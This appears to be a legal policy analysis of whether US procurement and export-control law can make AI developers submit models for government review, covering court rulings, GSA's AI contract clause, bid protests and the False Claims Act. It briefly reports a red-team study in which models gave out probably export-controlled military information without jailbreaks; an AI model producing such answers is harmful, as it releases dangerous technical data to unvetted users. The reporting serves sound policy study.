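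The Ninth Circuit matters most for an AI order. It covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are based, and Washington State, where Microsoft is based, and a company can generally sue federal officials where it has its headquarters. According to Law360's *State of Nebraska, et al v. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, et al*, the Labor Department asked the court to vacate *Nebraska v. Su* after Trump revoked the wage order. Arnold & Porter still treated the ruling as the court's position in March 2026. A vacated opinion is no longer binding in the circuit but remains persuasive, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted about the earlier vaccine ruling. One of these developers could therefore challenge a broad review order in its home circuit and cite *Nebraska v. Su* even if the ruling is vacated.

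### The major questions doctrine

The Fifth Circuit blocked the vaccine mandate on different grounds, the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, judges expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that it has given the executive branch a power of vast economic and political significance. The doctrine applied partly because the court had found "no serious limit on the President's authority" in the Act's text. Judges assume that Congress would not grant such a broad power in vague words or in a law about something else.

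According to Justia's summary of *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the court's main objection was that the government was imposing obligations on individual employees through their employer, which the judges called "truly unprecedented". Proskauer's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Injunction Preventing Enforcement of Contractor Vaccine Mandate* notes that the court also rejected the argument that the mandate had a close nexus with economy and efficiency. In the Fifth Circuit, a plausible argument about savings may therefore not be enough to justify a large, new power.

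Other judges have doubted that the doctrine applies to purchasing. A regulator's rule binds everyone it covers, whereas a buyer only sets the terms of its own purchases. The Fifth Circuit accepted this distinction in its 2025 wage ruling, which it later vacated. It noted that the doctrine had not yet limited the government's powers as an owner and buyer, and it thought the Act's wording was clear enough even if the doctrine applied.

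AI review would apply to a handful of companies, impose nothing on individual workers and test a product, so it would avoid the feature of the vaccine mandate that most troubled the Fifth Circuit. But deciding when the public may use a powerful new technology is a large decision, and Congress is debating it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court counted Congress's repeated refusal to pass a similar programme against the Environmental Protection Agency. A challenger could make the same argument using the failed and stalled AI bills.

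The Supreme Court has never settled the Procurement Act's scope. It came closest in 1979, in a case about President Johnson's anti-discrimination order, but decided that case on other grounds. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a different law but still affects the argument, because it ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The D.C. Circuit's *Kahn* decision gave "great respect" to decades of presidential practice under the Procurement Act. Courts may now give that practice less respect, although a long and consistent practice remains evidence of what a law means.

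In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency statute did not authorise the tariffs the president had imposed under it. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The decision makes it harder to defend the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, in its vaccine ruling, that the doctrine does not apply to presidents. But tariffs regulate private trade, so the decision does not settle whether the doctrine limits the government as a buyer.

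### Three orders a president might write

A president drafting an AI order could borrow reasoning from Trump's March 2026 order against what it calls "racially discriminatory DEI activities" by contractors. The White House's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* claims that such activities shrink the pool of workers and raise costs, which contractors pass on to the government. An AI order could similarly claim, for example, that untested models fail more often or cost more to secure.

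In October a federal judge in Baltimore declined to block President Trump's order on DEI by federal contractors while a lawsuit continued. The judge explained that the order prohibits only intentional discrimination that federal law already forbids (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). That is the order's best defence, but it would not be available for an order requiring AI review, because no existing law makes developers submit their models for review. The AI order would create a new duty, so its connection with purchasing would matter much more.

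That connection is easy to show if the order covers only the models that agencies buy. A test of whether a model leaks data or follows an attacker's instructions bears directly on the model's quality and suitability, two of the factors in *Kahn*. Even a court that reads the Act narrowly accepts that agencies may set specifications, and the president would be telling them to use a common one. The government would be acting as a buyer, so the major questions doctrine would probably not apply. The tests should still relate to the intended use, because an agency that wants a model to summarise correspondence would struggle to explain why it needs to test the model's ability to design biological molecules.

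An order limited to purchases could also cover the Pentagon, but its legal basis would be no stronger there. The main defence purchasing statute lacks the "economical and efficient" wording, according to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022), so presidents cite the Procurement Act for both civilian and military contracts. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to assess the models it uses.

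Suppose instead that the order made a contractor submit every model it sells to anyone. A developer that supplied a chatbot to the Labor Department would then have to submit a coding model that it sold only to banks. The government might learn something useful from this, because a developer's models often share an underlying model or the same safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so a flaw in one could affect the other. This argument is much weaker when two models have little in common, and the government would then need to make some broader claim about the supplier's reliability.

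*Kahn* offers real support for such an order, since Carter's limits also applied to a company's private business. The government would have a reasonable chance in the D.C. and Tenth Circuits but would probably lose in the Ninth and Eleventh. Those courts rejected Biden's wage and vaccine orders, even though the orders covered only people who worked on federal contracts or near those who did. The lawyers challenging Trump's DEI order say the Baltimore judge confined it to a contractor's work on the specific contract. If other judges do the same, there would be even less room for a rule about sales to banks.

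The hardest order to defend would make a company ineligible for federal contracts unless it completed review before releasing any model to the public, including free and open-weight models. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed essentially this in May, with the further requirement that the reviewer approve the model. The problem is that an agency can test a model just as well after its release, so making the public wait doesn't help the government as a customer.

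The government could reply that attackers might use a newly released model against federal networks, and that repairing the damage is expensive. The argument has some force, because *Kahn* accepted an indirect saving from lower inflation. But that saving would have appeared in the prices agencies paid, while a hacked network costs money whether or not the government ever buys from the developer. If avoiding any public expense were enough, a president could make contractors do almost anything that might prevent a crime or an accident, and the D.C. Circuit refused to grant such unlimited power. A court could also easily see the rule as regulation of private releases. The major questions doctrine would then apply most strongly, and any conflicting statute would apply in full, as one did in *Reich*.

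A careful drafter would therefore put the requirements in separate clauses and state that each applies even if the others are invalid. A court could then strike down the rule on public releases and leave the tests of purchased models in place.

### When Congress writes the condition

Most of these difficulties disappear if Congress itself requires the condition. Judges would not need to look for a nexus, because the duty would not depend on the president's general power over purchasing. A clear statute would also satisfy the major questions doctrine. If it conflicted with an older law, the later and more specific provision would normally prevail. The *Kahn* court noted that Congress has often added social and economic conditions to federal purchasing that have little to do with efficiency in the strict sense.

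Congress has used contracts to influence what companies do outside their federal work. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, even if they use it only outside federal contracts. A president who imposed a similar ban under the Procurement Act alone would face the same objections as one who ordered review of all a contractor's models.

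A purchasing law can take years to put into effect. In December 2022 Congress passed section 5949 of the 2023 defence act, which bars agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies. Congress set the ban to begin five years later. The bodies that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) did not propose a rule to carry it out until February 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts.

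Congress would also have to explicitly authorize delaying public releases. A law that only required agencies to buy reviewed models would not let a president demand review of everything else the supplier makes, and a court might read the narrower text as a sign that Congress had chosen not to go further. Even a clear statute would raise a constitutional question, because Congress, like the president, cannot use a contract to make a company give up its constitutional rights.

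## How a review requirement could be written into contracts and contested

Agencies that buy AI can already test the models and demand documents about them, mainly under a contract clause from GSA, the central buying agency, and a memo from the White House budget office. Neither requires developers to give the government a model before releasing it. Either could include that requirement, but purchasing law would limit its scope, and suppliers would have several chances to challenge it.

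### GSA's AI clause

GSA issued clause 552.239-7001 as a class deviation in late September 2026. Contracting officers had to start using it in new contracts on 19 October and can choose whether to add it to existing ones. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA also planned to add the clause to its pre-negotiated Schedule contracts in November.

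The clause covers purchases of products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, such as chatbots and document editors with built-in AI assistants. It generally does not cover AI that a contractor uses only inside its own business. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including click-through agreements.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, and Wiley describe its main duties:

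- Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The supplier must tell the agency about a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse, within seven days of identifying it.
- The agency may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time.
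- The supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

The 30-day trial is as long as the review in Executive Order 14409 but has a different purpose. The agency checks whether the new model can still do the agency's work, and the public may already have it. If another company owns the model and retires it, the supplier only has to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the replacement. The seven-day notice comes after the supplier has found the change, so agency staff may already be using the altered model.

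A main contractor normally has to pass the clause's requirements about foreign origin and control on to its subcontractors, but not for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models released with public weights but no training data or code, which include many of the best-known downloadable models, Chinese ones among them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected over the summer to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

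GSA dropped its most aggressive demands during drafting. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. GSA narrowed the licence in June. The final version also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". Jessica Tillipman responded to that change with "Hallelujah" in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. But agencies can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said she could not define.

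### Memo M-26-04 and what counts as material

The budget office memo sets out the principles that GSA mostly removed from its clause. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour "ideological dogmas". The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. In October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the same principles, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

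Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. A model card usually describes the model's training, known risks and test scores. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask for the vendor's bias test results, the instructions and filters that shape the model's answers, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator.

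The memo tells agencies to label the relevant requirements from both groups "material to eligibility and payment". The stated purpose is to help an agency terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A developer could therefore lose a contract over a missing model card. The lists include only items that vendors supply, so skipping a government review would not be grounds for termination under this memo. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

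Adding "the results of a government review" to the list would take one line, but it would probably also require a new memo. Under the current memo, extra requests should focus on actions directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, which does not seem to cover testing whether a model can write malware. Agencies should also avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

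### A review term in plain words

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wants an assistant that helps staff find evidence in disability claims. Calloway, a fictional company with 90 employees, offers its model, Wren, for $500,000 a month. The solicitation contains these terms:

- Before the award, the supplier must show that a government-approved reviewer has tested the version it is offering.
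- The supplier must give the VA the reviewer's findings, apart from classified details.
- Before moving VA staff to a new major version, the supplier must submit it to the reviewer and wait up to 30 days for the results.
- The supplier must not release a new major version to anyone until the reviewer has tested it.
- If the reviewer finds a serious danger, the supplier has 30 days to fix it, and the VA may suspend use of the model meanwhile.
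- With each invoice, the supplier must confirm that it has kept these promises.

Most of these terms protect the VA as a customer, but the ban on early release controls what Calloway can offer to people outside the VA. It is the only term that would guarantee review before the public gets a new model.

### Public notice

A single agency could put the review terms in one solicitation. Using them across the government would require a rule, and the quickest way to make one is a class deviation. Agencies now use these routinely. The Commerce Department (2025) issued one by memo to adopt rewritten versions of all 53 parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GSA issued another, effective immediately, to carry out Trump's March 2026 order on contractors' DEI activities.

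Imposing a review requirement quickly carries a legal risk. Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, a purchasing policy that significantly affects contractors normally cannot take effect until 60 days after the government publishes it for comment. Officials can waive this waiting period for urgent and compelling reasons, but the policy is then temporary and they must still invite comments.

GSA's experience with its own clause shows a safer way. It first circulated the March draft through its process for updating Schedule contracts and allowed very little time for feedback, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). It then published a new draft in the Federal Register, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which invited comments from 17 June to 3 August and warned that a deviation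 might follow. The clause became mandatory four months after publication. A challenger could still argue that the final text differed too much from the draft, but would have a weaker case than against a rule issued without notice.

### What the VA may ask for

The main competition statute for civilian agencies, 41 U.S.C. 3306, allows a restrictive term only as far as the agency needs it or a law authorises it. Wren would read veterans' medical records, so the VA can easily explain why it wants to know whether an attacker could extract them. The ban on early release would be hard to defend because it does not improve what the VA buys, which is also the problem with it under the Procurement Act.

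A presidential order on AI review could survive the challenges to the president's authority and still fail in a purchase where officials had no good reason to apply it. President Biden, for example, ordered agencies to require project labour agreements, a kind of collective bargaining agreement, on large construction projects. In *MVL USA v. United States* (2025), the Court of Federal Claims ruled that agencies had broken the competition rules by imposing the requirement on particular projects against the recommendations in their own market research.

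A less familiar statute, 41 U.S.C. 3311, may cause more trouble. It governs "qualification requirements", which are tests a bidder must complete before an agency awards a contract. The first of the VA's terms looks like one. The VA would have to explain in writing why the test was necessary and why it had to come before the award. It would also have to tell interested companies what the test required and roughly what it would cost, give them a prompt opportunity to take it, and tell any company that failed why it did.

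The federal review process of 2026 was badly suited to those duties. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and CAISI tests by agreement and has no general duty to accept every developer that applies. Calloway might therefore lose the contract because no reviewer had time for Wren, however safe the model was. The statute lets an agency waive several of the duties for up to two years if it would be unreasonable to specify the standards, but a waiver would still leave Calloway without a reviewer. The VA could solve this by accepting proof that a supplier had applied for review, and letting the 30 days run out if the reviewer did not act.

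Wren is also a commercial product, because Calloway sells it to the public. Federal law requires agencies to prefer commercial products to custom-made ones where they can. In *Palantir USG v. United States* (2018), an appeals court agreed that the Army had broken the law by planning to develop a new data system without properly checking whether a commercial product would meet its needs. An agency that wrote its review terms so narrowly that only a custom-built model could meet them would risk the same challenge.

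The rules for commercial purchases also keep contract terms close to those that private customers use, with exceptions for terms that carry out a statute or executive order. Private buyers test software but rarely forbid the seller to release its next product. Without a statute or executive order, the VA would probably need a waiver to include such a term. Trade groups raised related objections to GSA's clause. BSA, which represents software companies, asked for a wider exception for commercial products, and ACT, in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), asked GSA to preserve standard commercial terms.

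Some of the detailed rules may soon change. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports proposed rules on competition, terminations and protests, and *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers the FAR part on commercial products. The statutes will still apply unless Congress amends them.

### Who can protest, and where

Calloway has to decide quickly whether to object to the review terms, because a challenge to the terms of a solicitation must normally be filed before offers are due. If it waits until it has bid and lost, it will be too late.

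| Where | Who can bring the case | Deadline | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress | A company that has bid or plans to bid | For a challenge to the terms, before offers are due | A recommendation that the agency change the terms, plus legal costs |
| Court of Federal Claims | A company that has bid or plans to bid | For a challenge to the terms, before offers are due | An order blocking the terms or the award, or the cost of preparing a bid, but no lost profits |
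| Federal district court | A developer harmed by the president's order or a general rule | Usually six years, though delay makes an emergency order less likely | An order blocking the policy, but no damages |
| Board of contract appeals, or the Court of Federal Claims | A company that already has a contract | 90 days after the contracting officer's decision for a board, 12 months for the court | Money due under the contract, or a ruling that a termination was unjustified |

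GAO is usually the best place for Calloway to start. The agency normally cannot award the contract while GAO considers the protest, which can take up to 100 days, unless the agency finds that the need is too urgent to wait. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. Many protests also end before GAO rules because the agency agrees to make changes. In fiscal year 2024, GAO upheld 16% of the protests it decided on the merits, but by GAO's count, protesters got some relief in 52% of cases.

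Many developers could not use either of the first two routes. M-26-04 notes that agencies commonly get AI through resellers and other intermediaries. In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), the full Federal Circuit held that only an actual or prospective bidder may protest at the Court of Federal Claims, whose appeals it hears. Percipient had no right to sue because it had only hoped to supply its AI software to the main contractor. If Calloway sold Wren through a reseller, it would have to persuade the reseller to protest, and a reseller that also sold a dozen other models might not bother.

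A suit in district court avoids that problem but has to target the general policy. Calloway could argue there that the president lacked authority to order the condition. It could not use the suit to protest the VA's solicitation, because Congress has assigned those disputes to the Court of Federal Claims.

### Supplier responsibility and informal blacklisting

Before the award, the contracting officer must decide whether Calloway is a responsible supplier. Officials may add a special standard to the ordinary ones for a particular purchase if they announce it in the solicitation and apply it to every bidder. They could not reject Calloway for lacking a review that the solicitation did not require, even if they heard a rumour about a bad test after receiving its offer.

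If Calloway qualifies as a small business and the officer finds it not responsible, the officer must refer the case to the Small Business Administration. That agency can certify that Calloway is able to do the work, and its decision is final for that contract. The VA might avoid the referral by treating the review as a technical requirement for the product. Calloway would then argue that the VA was judging the company rather than Wren.

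The difference matters more when several agencies act together. An agency may reject Wren every time Wren fails a stated test, but it may not quietly decide that Calloway is unfit for any federal work. Formal debarment, which excludes a company across the government, requires notice and a chance to respond, and generally lasts no more than three years. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the D.C. Circuit ruled for a military supplier that had lost contracts because officials had doubts about its integrity that it was never given a chance to answer. Lawyers call this kind of informal exclusion de facto debarment.

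A company-wide condition could easily produce that result. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious flaw in a coding model that Calloway sells only to banks, and every agency then refuses to buy Wren. The agencies would be acting on one finding about a product none of them wanted. A published rule would make their refusals look less like a secret blacklist, but Calloway should still be able to contest the finding before it loses all federal business. Security exclusions follow separate laws, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit backed the Pentagon's use of such an exclusion against Anthropic.

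### When the model changes

Calloway wins the contract, and five months later Wren 2 is ready. Under GSA's existing clause, Calloway would try to give the VA 30 days with both the old and new versions, and could launch Wren 2 to the public on the first day of that period. Under the VA's review terms, agency staff would also have to wait for the reviewer before switching to Wren 2. The ban on early release would make every other customer wait too, and if the reviewer took the full 30 days, a competitor with no federal contracts would get a month's lead.

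The contract also has to define a "major version". A developer can change a model's behaviour with new instructions, filters or further training and keep the same name. If only a new name triggered review, Calloway could avoid review by releasing its biggest changes as Wren 1.9. GSA's seven-day notice depends on the effect of a change, which is harder to evade. But if review used the same standard, a supplier could not always tell whether a change needed review until it had tested it. Either way, urgent security fixes should be exempt, or the VA would have to run a model with a known flaw for a month while the reviewer examined the fix.

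Review also leaves a supplier less time to switch models when someone else controls the old one. Zava cites Anthropic's 61-day notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. A supplier that had built its product on that model and spent 30 of those days in review would have a month left to test the replacement with its customers and move them to it.

If the VA thought of these terms after signing the contract, it could not simply insert them, because changes to the terms of a commercial contract usually need both sides' agreement. Calloway could ask for more money in return. The VA would have more bargaining power when deciding whether to extend the contract for another year. M-26-04 likewise tells agencies to add its requirements to older contracts before they exercise an option to extend.

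### Ending the contract

Suppose the reviewer finds that Wren 2 gives novices substantial help with writing malware. The VA can suspend use at once, but its next options depend on what Calloway promised. If the contract required only a completed review, Calloway has met that requirement, and the VA can end the contract only "for convenience", a right federal agencies have in nearly every contract. The VA would then pay for the work already done and reasonable costs, but not for lost profits.

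If Calloway promised to fix serious dangers within 30 days and fails, the VA can terminate for cause. Calloway may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and the termination goes on a record that other agencies check. GSA's final clause caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, or $1.5 million on a $6 million order. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before such a termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

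Calloway could appeal, and might argue that the danger was not "serious" because other models gave the same help, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. A board that agreed would normally convert the termination into one for convenience, which would clear Calloway of the breach but not restore the contract. The drafters could avoid much of this argument by defining a serious danger in advance, perhaps on a published severity scale.

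### The False Claims Act

A supplier that knowingly submits false claims for payment risks more than its contract. Under the False Claims Act, where "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of about $14,300 to $28,600 per claim at 2025 rates. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

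Suppose Calloway submits Wren 2 for review, retrains it heavily afterwards and gives VA staff the altered version. For the next 12 months, it falsely states on its invoices that the reviewer tested the model in use. If a court treated the whole $6 million as the government's loss, Calloway would owe $18 million, plus roughly $170,000 to $340,000 in penalties. A court might set the loss much lower because the VA received a working assistant.

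The false statement must also have been material to the decision to pay. A label like the one in M-26-04 would help the government but would not be enough by itself, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material. If the VA kept paying after learning that Calloway had skipped the second review, that would be strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

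Selling through a reseller would not protect Calloway, because the act also covers a company that causes someone else to submit a false claim. Under GSA's clause, main contractors already show compliance partly through written statements from their subcontractors, so a reseller could easily submit an invoice that relies on a false assurance from the developer.

The wording of the confirmation matters for honest suppliers too. Calloway can check whether it submitted a particular version of Wren on a particular date, but it cannot be sure whether Wren contains a serious danger, and a careful lawyer would tell it not to sign an invoice confirming that it doesn't. If the confirmation covered only dates, versions and known test results, the VA could verify it, and the judgement about safety would be left to the reviewer.

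## Does export law reach the use of a model?

Export law gives the Commerce Department good grounds to control the transfer of a model's weights to a foreign person, but much weaker grounds to control a foreign person's use of a model that stays on an American server. The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated both as exports. A rule that made developers complete review before serving foreign users would have to do the same, unless Congress changed the law.

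### The two powers behind the June order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), and the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered exporting either model from the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and giving foreign persons access to it.

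Under Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the president must run a process across several agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider what other countries are developing and whether controls would work, and they must allow a period for public comment. Commerce then controls the identified technologies, and it can start by telling a single company that it needs a licence.

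The power to send a letter therefore seems to depend on an earlier identification. Commerce wrote to Anthropic three days after the models' release, which left no time for public comment on either model. In their June letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Commerce could reply that BIS, its export licensing bureau, asked for comments in November 2018 on a list of emerging technologies that included AI. But that list named whole fields of research, and a court might expect an identification to be more specific.

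Section 744.22, which concerns foreign military intelligence, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach certain users. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists intelligence bodies in ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person in the world, including civilians in countries not on that list.

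The government's best answer is that an online service cannot reliably tell the dentist from a Chinese intelligence officer, so only a worldwide restriction would work. Anthropic's difficulty in checking nationality supports this. But the regulation refers to "specific exports", and the same reasoning would let BIS restrict any online product whose customers are hard to identify. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Just Security noted that BIS has typically used such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers.

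Section 744.22 would also be a poor basis for a review condition. BIS considers applications under it with a presumption of denial, so a developer that had completed review would still face a likely refusal. Another part of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15), lets Commerce notify companies individually that they need a licence, and the House members asked whether Lutnick had relied on it too. A future letter could cite that provision and avoid the link to military intelligence, but the letter would still apply only to exports.

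### What counts as an export

The main definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*:

- **Export:** sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a deemed export).
- **Release:** letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or passing on either in speech or writing.
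- **Technology:** information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in the wording that DTSA's *Technology Definitions* reproduces.
- **Published:** available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website. Unclassified technology and software that meet this test are generally outside the regulations.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A person who runs a program doesn't normally learn how its programmers wrote it.

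A model does not fit neatly into these categories. Its weights resemble object code, because a computer can use them but a person cannot read them. They also contain the results of the developer's research, and BIS classed them as technology when it briefly gave them their own entry on the control list. Lutnick's letter controlled "the model" without specifying which category it belonged to. Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the model was necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations list "models" alongside blueprints and diagrams as a form technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996.

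### Four ways a foreigner might gain access

| Situation | What the foreign person gets | Likely position under current rules |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer in California works with the weights | The weights | A deemed export, if weights are technology |
| A customer in France uses the model online | Answers | Use of the model is not an export, but a particular answer might be |
| A French student in Ohio uses the model online | Answers | The same, and no item leaves the country |
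| Anyone downloads weights from a public website | The weights | Outside the regulations, because the weights are published |

The engineer's case is the easiest for Commerce. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A developer could argue that weights are closer to object code, but relying on that argument would be a serious legal risk. Rozenshtein also warns that a control on weights might shut out the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

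Foreign employees who only use an unreleased model raise a different problem, because the internal version may lack the safeguards that the public version will have. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* suggests that AI companies adopt the control plans already common in defence companies and research universities. Under such a plan, a company would log how employees use the model, screen staff and train them in export rules.

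BIS's past advice favours the developer in the case of the customer in France. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that the customer must not be able to download the software or receive a licence key for it. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but receives no part of the model.

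Commerce might argue that a login is a kind of licence key. Since December 2024, the regulations have applied the same controls to a key that lets someone use software as to the software itself. But if every login counted as a key, almost all hosted software would fall under the rule, and the three advisory opinions would have very little effect.

A developer might, however, copy the weights to a data centre in France to give faster service or keep customers' data in Europe. That is an export, whoever uses the model afterwards, because the weights leave the United States. The regulations exempt some transfers protected by end-to-end encryption, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that exemption because a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Commerce could therefore require review for hosting a model abroad with much less legal risk than if it required review for all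 foreign use. A developer could avoid the requirement by serving everyone from the United States, though it might lose customers who need their data kept in their own country.

Commerce has an even weaker case against the student in Ohio. Nothing crosses a border, so the government has to show that using the model releases technology or source code, but a chatbot user never sees the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either.

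Public weights are different because the file does leave the country, but the export regulations exclude published information. BIS could add an exception to this exclusion, as it already has for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine can use to make a gun. A similar exception for powerful model weights would raise free-speech objections and come too late for any model already in circulation. If a letter arrived before a developer posted its weights, the question would be harder because the weights would not yet be published.

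Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the same exclusion for Fable 5, which was widely available. The regulations count subscriptions open to anyone as a form of publication. But Fable 5's subscribers received only answers, not the software or the weights, so this defence looks weak.

University researchers have a separate exemption for fundamental research that they intend to publish. They keep it even if they voluntarily submit the work for government review before publication, provided they release it in line with the review. A voluntary scheme could therefore include academic developers of open models without bringing their work under export controls.

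### Dangerous answers and copied models

Commerce's strongest argument for applying export law to online use is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. An example is an answer that gives a foreign user the design of a controlled radar component. It makes no difference that a machine wrote the answer, and the developer has clearly released it to the user.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models would give out export-controlled information, according to Just Security's article on model outputs. Working with an expert on military export rules, it asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate. The State Department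 runs the military export rules, but the Commerce Department's definition of technology works in much the same way.

Developers could not avoid export controls by arguing that models learn from public sources, because a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and an answer to one person is not a publication. The developer would probably be the exporter, because it decides who can use the model. Civil export penalties do not require intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

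The relevant answers in the Fable 5 dispute were about software vulnerabilities. The control list already covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", but exempts disclosing vulnerabilities to people who can fix them. An exploit written for a stranger abroad might therefore need a licence, while a bug report to the software's maintainer would not.

But this argument supports controls on particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted the whole model. Most of what foreigners ask a chatbot for, such as a translation or a summary of a contract, is not technology in the legal sense. To justify blocking everything, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones, which was what the two sides disputed. BIS's statement about potential access also counts against a ban based on answers the model has not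 yet given.

Commerce could argue instead that using a model lets a competitor copy it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities this way. Commerce might say that if a competitor can reproduce much of a model's ability by questioning it, access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology.

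Harvard Law Review responds by citing object code, which BIS leaves out of the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Ordinary use does not become a release just because a long and difficult extraction is possible. Distillation also takes far more queries than most customers send, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use by suspected copiers than to cut off everyone abroad.

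### Remote access in Congress and in the November rule

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items already subject to the export regulations. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority for this, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power BIS already had. The bill is useful evidence for that reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber cannot settle what an older law means.

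The bill was still pending on 30 June, and no report of its enactment had appeared by early December. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless it passes first. If it passed, BIS would still have to decide which models to control and write a rule for them. The bill would fix the weakest part of an export condition, the claim that using a model counts as an export, but would not itself require anyone to submit a model for review.

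BIS then issued its own rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts powerful chips in data centres rather than the models that run on them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

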